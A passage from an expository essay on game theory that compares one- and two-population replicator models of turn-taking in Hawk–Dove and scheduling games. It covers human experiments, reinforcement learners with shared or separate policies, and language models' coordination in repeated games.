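There was a second deviation. At κ = 0.4 and below, only 58% of participants played Hawk instead of 67%. Martínez Martínez (2016), in *Three essays on equilibrium selection with coupled populations*, explains both this and the weak separation at κ = 0.6 by noise in people's choices. In this model, a person picks Hawk with probability

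1/(1 + e^(−λΔ))

where Δ is Hawk's advantage in points and λ measures how strongly people respond to it. With λ = 0 they choose at random, and with a very large λ they nearly always choose the better action. Noise pulls the share of hawks towards one half, and it also delays the split, because people respond only weakly to the small advantages that a small gap creates.

The direction of both effects is right, but no single value of λ gives the right size for both. The value that best fits all the data, 2.51, implies that the groups begin to separate at κ ≈ 0.60, which is reasonable, but also that 64% of people play Hawk in the mixed state. Lowering this share to 58% takes a λ of about 0.45, and with that much noise the groups would not separate even at κ = 1. Noise should also have lowered the share of hawks in the one-group periods in California, where it was 69%. Something else probably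 made the Düsseldorf participants less hawkish. Risk aversion or a dislike of unequal payoffs would have this effect, but Oprea and colleagues looked for both in their own data and found no sign of either.

A later study by the same team, Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2021), extends the model to all symmetric games with two strategies. The space of payoffs and κ divides into ten regions with different sets of stable states. In some of these states, one population is again pure and the other mixed. In continuous-time experiments with 48 variants, behaviour largely matched the theory, but it ended up further from the predicted state when the eigenvalues there were closer to zero. This suggests that the strength of the pull towards a stable state matters in practice, as well as its direction. That is a reason to take the weak eigenvalues of turn-taking among impatient players seriously.

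### How separate turn-taking populations have to be

The same thresholds apply to Perera and colleagues' scheduling game, in which PPA and APA take turns. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, APA is the better rule when fewer than 11.5% of a player's opponents use it.

Suppose that the first population uses only PPA and the second only APA. In the first, a share κ of the opponents use APA, so PPA is the better rule if κ is above 11.5%. In the second, a share 1 − κ of the opponents use APA, so APA is the better rule only if 1 − κ is below 11.5%. Full separation therefore requires

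κ > 88.5%

or about eight out of nine encounters between the populations. This is much more than the 67% in the Hawk–Dove experiments, because two APA players who meet do so much damage to each other. Even a few encounters within the APA population make the rule unattractive.

As before, the mix loses its stability at κ = 1/2, and between the two thresholds the first population uses only PPA while a share 0.115/(1 − κ) of the second uses APA. The average costs per round are:

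| κ | Rules in the two populations | First population's cost | Second population's cost | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.5 | 11.5% APA in both | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.969 |
| 0.8 | all PPA; 58% APA | 0.876 | 0.969 | 0.922 |
| 0.9 | all PPA; all APA | 0.758 | 0.942 | 0.850 |
| 1 | all PPA; all APA | 0.731 | 0.769 | 0.750 |

At κ = 0.8, the first population gets all of the improvement over the mix. The second gains nothing because its members still use both rules, which must therefore have the same cost. Even at κ = 0.9, a tenth of the second population's encounters are between two APA players, which accounts for 0.25 of its cost of 0.942. The two roles are nearly equal only when members of the same population hardly ever meet each other.

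For general p and δ, the condition for full separation is

κ > 1 − (δ − p)/(2(1 + δ))

The right-hand side is always above 75%, however patient the players are and however small the inconvenience of moving. At δ = 0.51 and p = 0.5 it is 99.7%. Two equally large groups of households that share one electricity market and meet at random would have κ = 1/2, which is far too low. They would need to recognise each other's group, or use one of the other ways of assigning roles described in the previous section.

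### What the experiments do not test

In both continuous-time experiments, participants saw accurate information on screen about each action's current payoff. Arigapudi, Heller and Schreiber (2021) show in *Sampling Dynamics and Stable Mixing in Hawk–Dove Games* that the prediction can change if people see only a few past encounters. In one of their models, each newcomer observes a small sample of opponents' actions and chooses the best reply to it.

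To see how this can undo a full split, suppose that Hawk is the better choice when fewer than 80% of opponents are hawks, and that half of the newcomers observe one opponent and half observe four. A newcomer to the dovish population who happens to observe a rare dove among the hawks will play Hawk, even with a sample of four, because three hawks out of four is only 75%. A newcomer to the hawkish population who observes a rare hawk among the doves will play Dove only if that was the whole sample. If a share e₁ of the hawkish population plays Dove and a share e₂ of the dovish population plays Hawk, and both shares are small, they change at the rates

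de₁/dt ≈ 0.5e₂ − e₁

de₂/dt ≈ 2.5e₁ − e₂

The product of 0.5 and 2.5 is more than 1, so the deviations amplify each other and the populations leave the split. If everyone observed four opponents, the first coefficient would be zero and the deviations would die out. Arigapudi and colleagues find that under such conditions two populations can settle in a mixed state with frequent fights, and they predict this outcome for an experiment in which participants see only their own opponent's behaviour. House buyers and sellers, who know little about other people's negotiations, may be closer to this case than to the laboratory experiments.

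The more important limit for turn-taking is that both experiments used the payoffs of a one-shot game. People could change their actions continuously, but they always played against the average of a group, so they had no particular partner who could return a favour or retaliate. Nobody could use a rule like APA, which depends on what one opponent did last. The experiments show that people separate into roles when the payoffs of simple actions favour it, but not whether people would learn rules for a whole repeated game in the same way. Learning such rules is harder because a rule's payoff becomes visible only after many rounds.

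In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) studied infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas in continuous time. They found that cooperation declines as the number of players rises, even when the minimum discount factor for cooperation stays the same. But they varied the size of the group, not the share of encounters between two groups, so the 88.5% threshold for PPA and APA remains a prediction that nobody has tested on people.

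## Learning agents as populations

Software agents can play millions of rounds, enough to learn rules for a whole repeated game. The replicator equation can describe even two such agents, because an agent that chooses at random among several actions resembles a population. The probability of each action corresponds to a population share, and learning corresponds to imitation or reproduction. Two agents that learn separately correspond to two populations, because each earns payoffs against the other but compares only its own actions.

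### From a learning rule to the replicator equation

Wellman and colleagues credit several researchers, including Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin, with linking reinforcement learning to replicator dynamics. Börgers and Sarin's 1997 paper, *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics*, uses a learning rule that the economist John Cross proposed in the 1970s. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1. After an agent takes an action and receives payoff u, it multiplies the probabilities of all other actions by 1 − θu, where θ is a small positive step size, and adds the freed probability to the action it took.

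Let uᵢ be the expected payoff of action i. With probability xᵢ the agent takes action i, and xᵢ then rises by θuᵢ(1 − xᵢ) on average. With probability xⱼ it takes another action j, and xᵢ falls by θuⱼxᵢ. Adding these up gives the expected change

θxᵢ[uᵢ − (x₁u₁ + x₂u₂ + …)]

The sum in round brackets is the agent's own average payoff. If the other agent uses the mix y, then uᵢ = (Ay)ᵢ, and the expression is θ times the right-hand side of the two-population replicator equation.

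In Hawk–Dove, dividing the payoffs of 0, 15, 3 and 9 by 15 brings them into the required range. If both agents play Hawk half of the time and θ = 0.1, one round has four equally likely results for the first agent:

| Own action | Other's action | Payoff | Probability of Hawk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Hawk | 0 | 0.50 |
| Hawk | Dove | 1 | 0.55 |
| Dove | Hawk | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| Dove | Dove | 0.6 | 0.47 |

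The average is 0.5025. The replicator equation gives the same increase, because Hawk earns 0.5 while the average payoff is 0.45, and 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

The change in a single round has a standard deviation of about 0.03, much larger than this average. Over 1/θ rounds, the average changes add up to an amount that does not depend on θ, while the random deviations partly cancel and add up to an amount proportional to √θ. If the steps are small enough, two agents therefore stay close to the path of the two-population equations for any fixed length of time.

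Learning agents need not stay close to the replicator equations forever. Every positive payoff strengthens the action that produced it, even if another action would have earned more. An agent can therefore repeat a poor action until it practically never tries the alternative. Two agents playing matching pennies for payoffs of 0.8 and 0.2 can settle on a fixed pair of actions this way, although their action probabilities would cycle forever under the replicator equations.

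### How exploration can restore a mixed state

Many learning agents explore on purpose. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate Qᵢ of what each action i earns and moves the estimates towards the payoffs it observes. A common version chooses action i with a probability proportional to e^(Qᵢ/T), where a higher temperature T means more exploration. Martínez Martínez used the same rule for noisy choices, with λ in place of 1/T.

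Suppose that all estimates move towards the current expected payoffs at the same rate, so dQᵢ/dt = α(uᵢ − Qᵢ). Since ln xᵢ equals Qᵢ/T plus a term that is the same for all actions, the estimates drop out of the equations. After a change in the unit of time, what remains is

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ay)ᵢ − x·Ay] − T xᵢ[ln xᵢ − (x₁ ln x₁ + x₂ ln x₂ + …)]

The first term is the replicator equation. The second raises the probability of rare actions and lowers that of common ones, whatever they earn.

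This changes the argument that no mixed state can attract two populations. In Hawk–Dove, let u₁ and u₂ again be the logarithms of the ratio of Hawk to Dove for the two agents. Then

du₁/dt = 6 − 9s₂ − Tu₁

du₂/dt = 6 − 9s₁ − Tu₂

Without exploration, u₁ changes at a rate that depends only on the other agent, so a region of starting states keeps its area as the states evolve. Exploration also pulls each agent back towards an even mix, which makes the area shrink at rate 2T.

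In matching pennies, any amount of exploration is enough to make the mixed equilibrium attracting. The eigenvalues there change from ±i to −T ± i, so the closed loops become inward spirals. In Hawk–Dove, exploration has to overcome the force that drives the two agents apart. At the state where both play Hawk with probability s, a small gap between them grows at rate 9s(1 − s) − T. This is positive as long as T is below about 2.19, which is the noise level at which the people in Düsseldorf would no longer have separated. The agents' final probabilities of Hawk are:

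| Temperature T | More hawkish agent | Less hawkish agent |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | over 99% | 5% |
| 2 | 81% | 34% |
| 2.5 | 58% | 58% |

Above the threshold, two separate learners behave like a single population even though they are not required to be alike. If they explore less as training goes on, as many learning agents do, they can stay near a common mix early in training and separate once T falls below the threshold.

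The same calculation applies to the scheduling game with p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, if the agents choose only between PPA and APA. The threshold is T ≈ 0.42, where both agents use APA about 30% of the time. Their average cost there is 1.03 per round, more than the cost of 1 if they never cooperated. Exploration at this level prevents turn-taking and also makes the agents go Away together too often.

### One shared policy or two

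Developers often train one policy, a rule that maps what an agent observes to its action probabilities, and use copies of it for all the players. The copies always have the same probabilities, so training moves only along the diagonal. Separately trained policies start with small differences and can move off the diagonal.

Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show how much a shared policy can lose. In their example, an even number n of agents each choose 0 or 1. All receive a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the other way round, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn 1 every time. If all agents choose 0 with the same probability q, the expected reward is

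2q^(n/2)(1 − q)^(n/2)

The best choice is q = 1/2, which gives 2/2ⁿ. Two agents get half of the maximum, four get an eighth and ten get about 0.2%.

The exponential loss occurs because particular agents must form each half. If any even split earned the reward, ten agents tossing coins would get it about 25% of the time. With two agents, the two requirements are equivalent, and copies without memory or an identifier can earn at most half the maximum reward on average.

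Retraining one of the copies does not necessarily help. In *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria*, Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2022) study games in which all players receive the same payoff. They prove that if no small change to a shared strategy raises the payoff, then no player can raise it by changing strategy alone, however large the change. This is because if one player could gain by switching to some action, all players could gain by each shifting a tiny amount of probability to it. With such a small shift, one player's action is much more likely to change than two players' actions at once.

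Their example has two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The payoff is 2 if the taxis serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best shared policy is a coin toss, which earns 1.5 on average. If one taxi goes to work 60% of the time while the other keeps tossing a coin, the average is still 1.5. If the other taxi also changes, going home 60% of the time, the average rises to 1.52. The coin toss therefore has the highest payoff along the diagonal, where both taxis use the same policy, and the lowest across it, where their policies shift equally in opposite directions, like the mixed state in Hawk–Dove.

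Emmons and colleagues also prove that if the best shared strategy involves randomising, it is no longer a local optimum once players may use different strategies, except in certain games with ties. To see how often the best shared strategy is random, they generated 100 games at each of 16 combinations of two to five players and two to five actions. In games with random payoffs, the best shared strategy they found involved randomising in 36% to 60% of cases, depending on the combination. In coordination games it never did, because all players earn most by choosing the same action. Sharing a policy therefore restricts the outcome in many games but not all.

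### Giving each agent an identifier

*When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (2025) describes the trade-off in using separate policies: agents that share fewer parameters can behave more differently but learn less efficiently. One compromise is to keep a shared policy and give each copy its number as an input. In the terms used earlier, this creates one population with visible roles.

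Tessera, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *HyperMARL*, compared all three designs in two games. One rewards agents for choosing different actions and the other for choosing the same one. Agents see what everyone did before, and each game lasts ten steps. The average rewards over ten training runs, with 1 as the best score, were:

| Game | Agents | Separate policies | Shared policy | Shared policy with identifier |
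|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose different actions | 2 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Choose different actions | 16 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Choose the same action | 2 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Choose the same action | 16 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

With two agents that need to differ, the shared policy earned exactly the half that Kuba and colleagues' formula gives. Adding the identifier closed only about a third of the gap to separate policies. In principle it could have closed the whole gap, since a large enough network can represent any division of roles. Tessera and colleagues trace the problem to training. When one network processes the identifier together with an agent's other observations, an update that teaches one agent its role can undo what another has learned. Agents that received only the identifier did better in this game.

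To fix this, they use a second network that generates each agent's full set of parameters from its identifier. Across 22 test scenarios with up to 30 agents, this design was competitive with six alternatives and produced about as much variety in behaviour as separate policies.

Agents without identifiers can also use randomness to take different roles. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) describes a method in which identical agents each broadcast a string of random bits. If all the strings differ, the agents can rank themselves by their strings and divide the roles by rank. Without randomness, identical agents provably cannot reach the best payoff when they have to act differently. In a repeated game, players that share a policy with memory can randomise until their actions differ and then take turns. This brought the cost in the scheduling game down to 0.786. The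 diagonal therefore restricts agents that choose once much more than agents with memory.

### What separate learners do in repeated games

Experiments on learners in repeated games test different parts of this theory. Perera and colleagues ran the ones closest to the scheduling game, training two agents with one appliance each. Each agent adjusted its policy to lower its own cost, using batches of 10,000 two-day episodes. With the added reward described earlier, the agents began to alternate and their total cost fell markedly. In a second setting, each agent had two appliances and the game had two equilibria, one of them better for every agent. With the reward, the agents reached the better equilibrium more often.

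This supports the prediction that separate learners can reach turn-taking, but only with a very strong incentive. In these runs, the agents' learning signal weighted the bonus at 99% and their actual costs at 1%. The agents saw the day's prices but not the other agent's last move, so they cannot have been using PPA or APA, which copy that move. Perera and colleagues report an average over many runs, which does not show how many pairs learned to alternate. They did not train a shared policy for comparison.

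Separate learners can also end up in a much less equal arrangement. Fujimoto and Kaneko (2019), in *Emergence of Exploitation as Symmetry Breaking in Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, model two players with the same payoffs and the same learning rule. Each has two probabilities, one of cooperating after the other player cooperated and one of cooperating after the other defected. If x is the first of these, it changes according to

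dx/dt = x(1 − x) × (how often the other player cooperates) × (payoff of cooperating − payoff of defecting)

The equation resembles the replicator equation, but its payoffs include all later effects of a move, and the probability of a move in a given situation changes faster if that situation comes up more often. The players end in mutual cooperation, mutual defection or stable exploitation, in which one cooperates much more than the other. Small differences in where they start can change which of these they reach.

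An example with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 shows why the exploited player does not leave:

| Player | Cooperates after cooperation | Cooperates after defection | Cooperates overall | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45% | 7% | 30% | 2.92 |
| Second | 90% | 47% | 60% | 1.42 |

If the second player never cooperated, the first would cooperate less, and the second player's payoff would fall to 1.28. If the second player always cooperated, its payoff would be 1.36. The first player cannot gain by cooperating more or less often either. Linearising Fujimoto and Kaneko's equations at this point shows that after a small disturbance the players return to this state or a nearby one.

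Extortion lasted only if one side had a fixed rule or changed much more slowly. Here both players learn at the same speed and have fully adjusted to each other. Two copies of a shared policy could never reach this state because they would cooperate equally often. Training the players separately therefore makes exploitation possible as well as turn-taking.

In a single population of many learners, differences in learning rates can matter more than any division into sides. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulate 2,500 agents that start with random strategies, each defined by two probabilities. Each agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against all the others, then shifts its strategy in the direction that raises its own average payoff fastest. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 0.5 and raises the other player's by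 1.

The population ended in permanent defection when every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, but in generous tit-for-tat when the rates were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average. In the second case, agents nearly always returned cooperation and forgave about half of all defections, which gave them almost the best possible payoff.

The explanation depends on r, how much more likely a partner is to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Each additional act of cooperation lowers an agent's payoff by 0.5 and brings back r, so it is worthwhile only if r is above 0.5. In a random population r averages zero, and all agents quickly stop forgiving defections. If they all learn at the same rate, too few still return cooperation after this to make cooperating worthwhile, but if rates differ, the slow learners have kept enough of their original willingness to return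 it. Wolfe and Plotkin also prove that a population can recover cooperation after a disturbance if its learning rates vary, but not if they are equal.

Unlike in the Red King effect, the slow learners do not gain a better role, because everyone ends up with nearly the same rule. A single population can represent this outcome, but the standard replicator equation does not account for members of one population learning at different speeds.

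### Language models

Unlike these learners, language models usually play with fixed parameters, so they can adapt only by reading the history of the game. But copies of one model resemble agents that share a policy, and the same problem arises when they have to act differently from each other.

Akata and colleagues (2025) had language models play repeated games, including Bach or Stravinsky, also called the Battle of the Sexes. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 could predict an alternating pattern when asked but did not act on its prediction. Coordination improved significantly when the researchers prompted the model to predict the other player's move before choosing its own.

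Results for newer models are mixed. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tests models on scenarios based on standard games. Without communication, two players chose the same option in only 47% of Battle of the Sexes cases, about as often as if they had chosen at random. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, many of them repeated. Coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, but these rates do not show whether players took turns or one always gave way. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma varied much more, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two agents built on different models can therefore start far from the diagonal, before any learning.

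In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested copies of 13 models in about 53,000 single-round games. The copies could not communicate, but they knew that the other players were copies of themselves. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint payoff to 1 for the best, with 0 for the payoff of the worst symmetric equilibrium. Many models did well when the copies had to make the same choice, but several smaller models scored below −0.5 when the copies had to choose differently, because both copies tended to choose the same thing.

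The two most advanced models did much better. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash reached the maximum score in five of the seven types of game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in four, including the one in which players gain by choosing different actions, but only between 0.47 and 0.60 in the Battle of the Sexes.

Copies with identical prompts could not have done this. Two players who choose independently between two options, with the same probabilities, differ at most half of the time. The copies must have used some difference between their prompts, probably the labels Player 1 and Player 2. If so, these models used only a player number to divide the roles, without any training in the game.

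Other agents do not manage this on their own, like the Qwen and Granite pairs that switched in step. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model ten steps to collect eight balls. If both reached for the same ball, neither got it. With no randomness in their output, the agents never finished, even when the researchers called one the leader and the other the follower. After each collision, both revised their choice in the same way and collided again. Agents that picked remaining balls at random would have needed 5.7 steps on average.

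A label helps only if the agents share a rule for using it. Yuan and colleagues therefore prompted each agent to work out from the scene how the team should divide the work, and then to take the part its label indicated. Across all versions of the task, including those where the agents had to choose the same target, this raised success to 99.6%, compared with 71.1% for agents that tried to predict each other. Predictions were more than 90% accurate in games where the agents had to match, but only about 30% accurate where they had to differ. An agent that assumes its partner reasons as it does, and then avoids the partner's predicted choice, can fail because its partner does the same.

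### Where the analogy breaks

Real learners take steps of finite size, which can lower the reward instead of raising it. In an example by Kuba and colleagues, two agents choose numbers and both receive the product of the two. Their choices average −0.25 and 0.25, so the average reward is −0.06. The first agent would gain by raising its number and the second by lowering its own. With very small steps, both averages approach zero and the reward improves. If both agents move by 1 together, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the reward falls to −0.56. If the second agent waits until the first has moved, it raises its number instead, and the reward becomes 0.94. For this reason, agents update in turn in Kuba and colleagues' training method.

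Under the replicator equations, two populations that have separated into hawks and doves stay that way, but noisy learners can switch roles. Couto, Santos and Hilbe (2026), in *Evolution of noisy learning in games*, model two learners who occasionally reconsider their action and are more likely to switch if the alternative pays more. In their example of Snowdrift, mutual cooperation pays 1, a lone defector gets 1.5, a lone cooperator gets 0.1 and two defectors get nothing. Two equally noisy learners are in one of the asymmetric equilibria in 63% of rounds if they respond weakly to payoffs and in 91% if they respond strongly. Chance sometimes moves them from one equilibrium to the other, so over time each has the better role equally often.

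In this example, the noisier of two learners earns more. A lone cooperator loses only 0.1 by defecting, so the noisier learner often leaves that role by accident. The less noisy learner then does better by cooperating, which gives the noisier one the better role. The noisier learner leaves the better role less often because it would lose 0.5 by doing so. The less noisy learner is the one that adjusts, much like the fast population in the Red King effect.

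Large networks break a further assumption. In the replicator equation, the share of one strategy can change without affecting how the population behaves in other situations. A network uses the same parameters in many situations, so learning in one can change its behaviour in another. The learning rule matters as well. If an agent with two actions adjusts the scores behind its probabilities in the direction that raises its expected payoff, as policy-gradient methods do, the probability x of the first action changes according to

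dx/dt = 2x²(1 − x)² × (payoff of the first action − payoff of the second)

The action with the higher payoff still gains probability, so the Hawk–Dove saddle and the two stable corners remain. But an action played with probability 1% recovers about fifty times more slowly than under the replicator equation. An agent that has nearly stopped going Away may therefore appear to have settled on never cooperating when it is still learning, but very slowly.

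The equations also assume that each agent treats the other's current behaviour as given. An agent that anticipates how its partner will learn may accept a lower payoff now to change what the partner does later. This turns learning into bargaining, as when an opponent refuses to be extorted. Wolfe and Plotkin cite work by Foerster and colleagues on how hard it is for learners with many possible rules to reach cooperation without such foresight. They also cite a result by McAvoy and colleagues that two learners usually fail to reach the best cooperative outcome, whereas a large pool of learners who rarely meet the same partner can succeed. The number of learners can therefore matter even if each has its own policy.

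### When the choice of model changes the forecast

For learning agents, the first thing to check is whether the best stable outcome requires the two sides to behave differently. When it doesn't, as in a Stag Hunt, the one- and two-population models allow the same cooperative outcome and differ only in the chance of reaching it. For games that do require different behaviour, the forecast depends on what can distinguish the agents and on who meets whom.

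Suppose a company trains one scheduling agent that chooses between PPA and APA, and sells it to every household. With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.95, if the copies have no identifiers, each household's cost is 0.969 per round, as in the one-population model. An identifier that determines who goes first could lower this to 0.75 if the agents learn to use it in training.

Training a separate agent for each household would not be enough. If all the agents meet at random, individual agents may specialise, but the pool still settles near 11.5% APA, with the same cost, because APA loses its advantage above that share whoever uses it. Two companies with equal market shares and different agents have the same problem, because only half of all encounters are between the companies, and full separation requires 88.5% of encounters to be.

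The two-population forecast fits best when the same two agents learn together over a long time, each with its own policy, and explore little by the end. Even then, it predicts turn-taking only if the agents can observe and react to each other's moves, are patient enough, and start from conditions in which turn-taking can spread.
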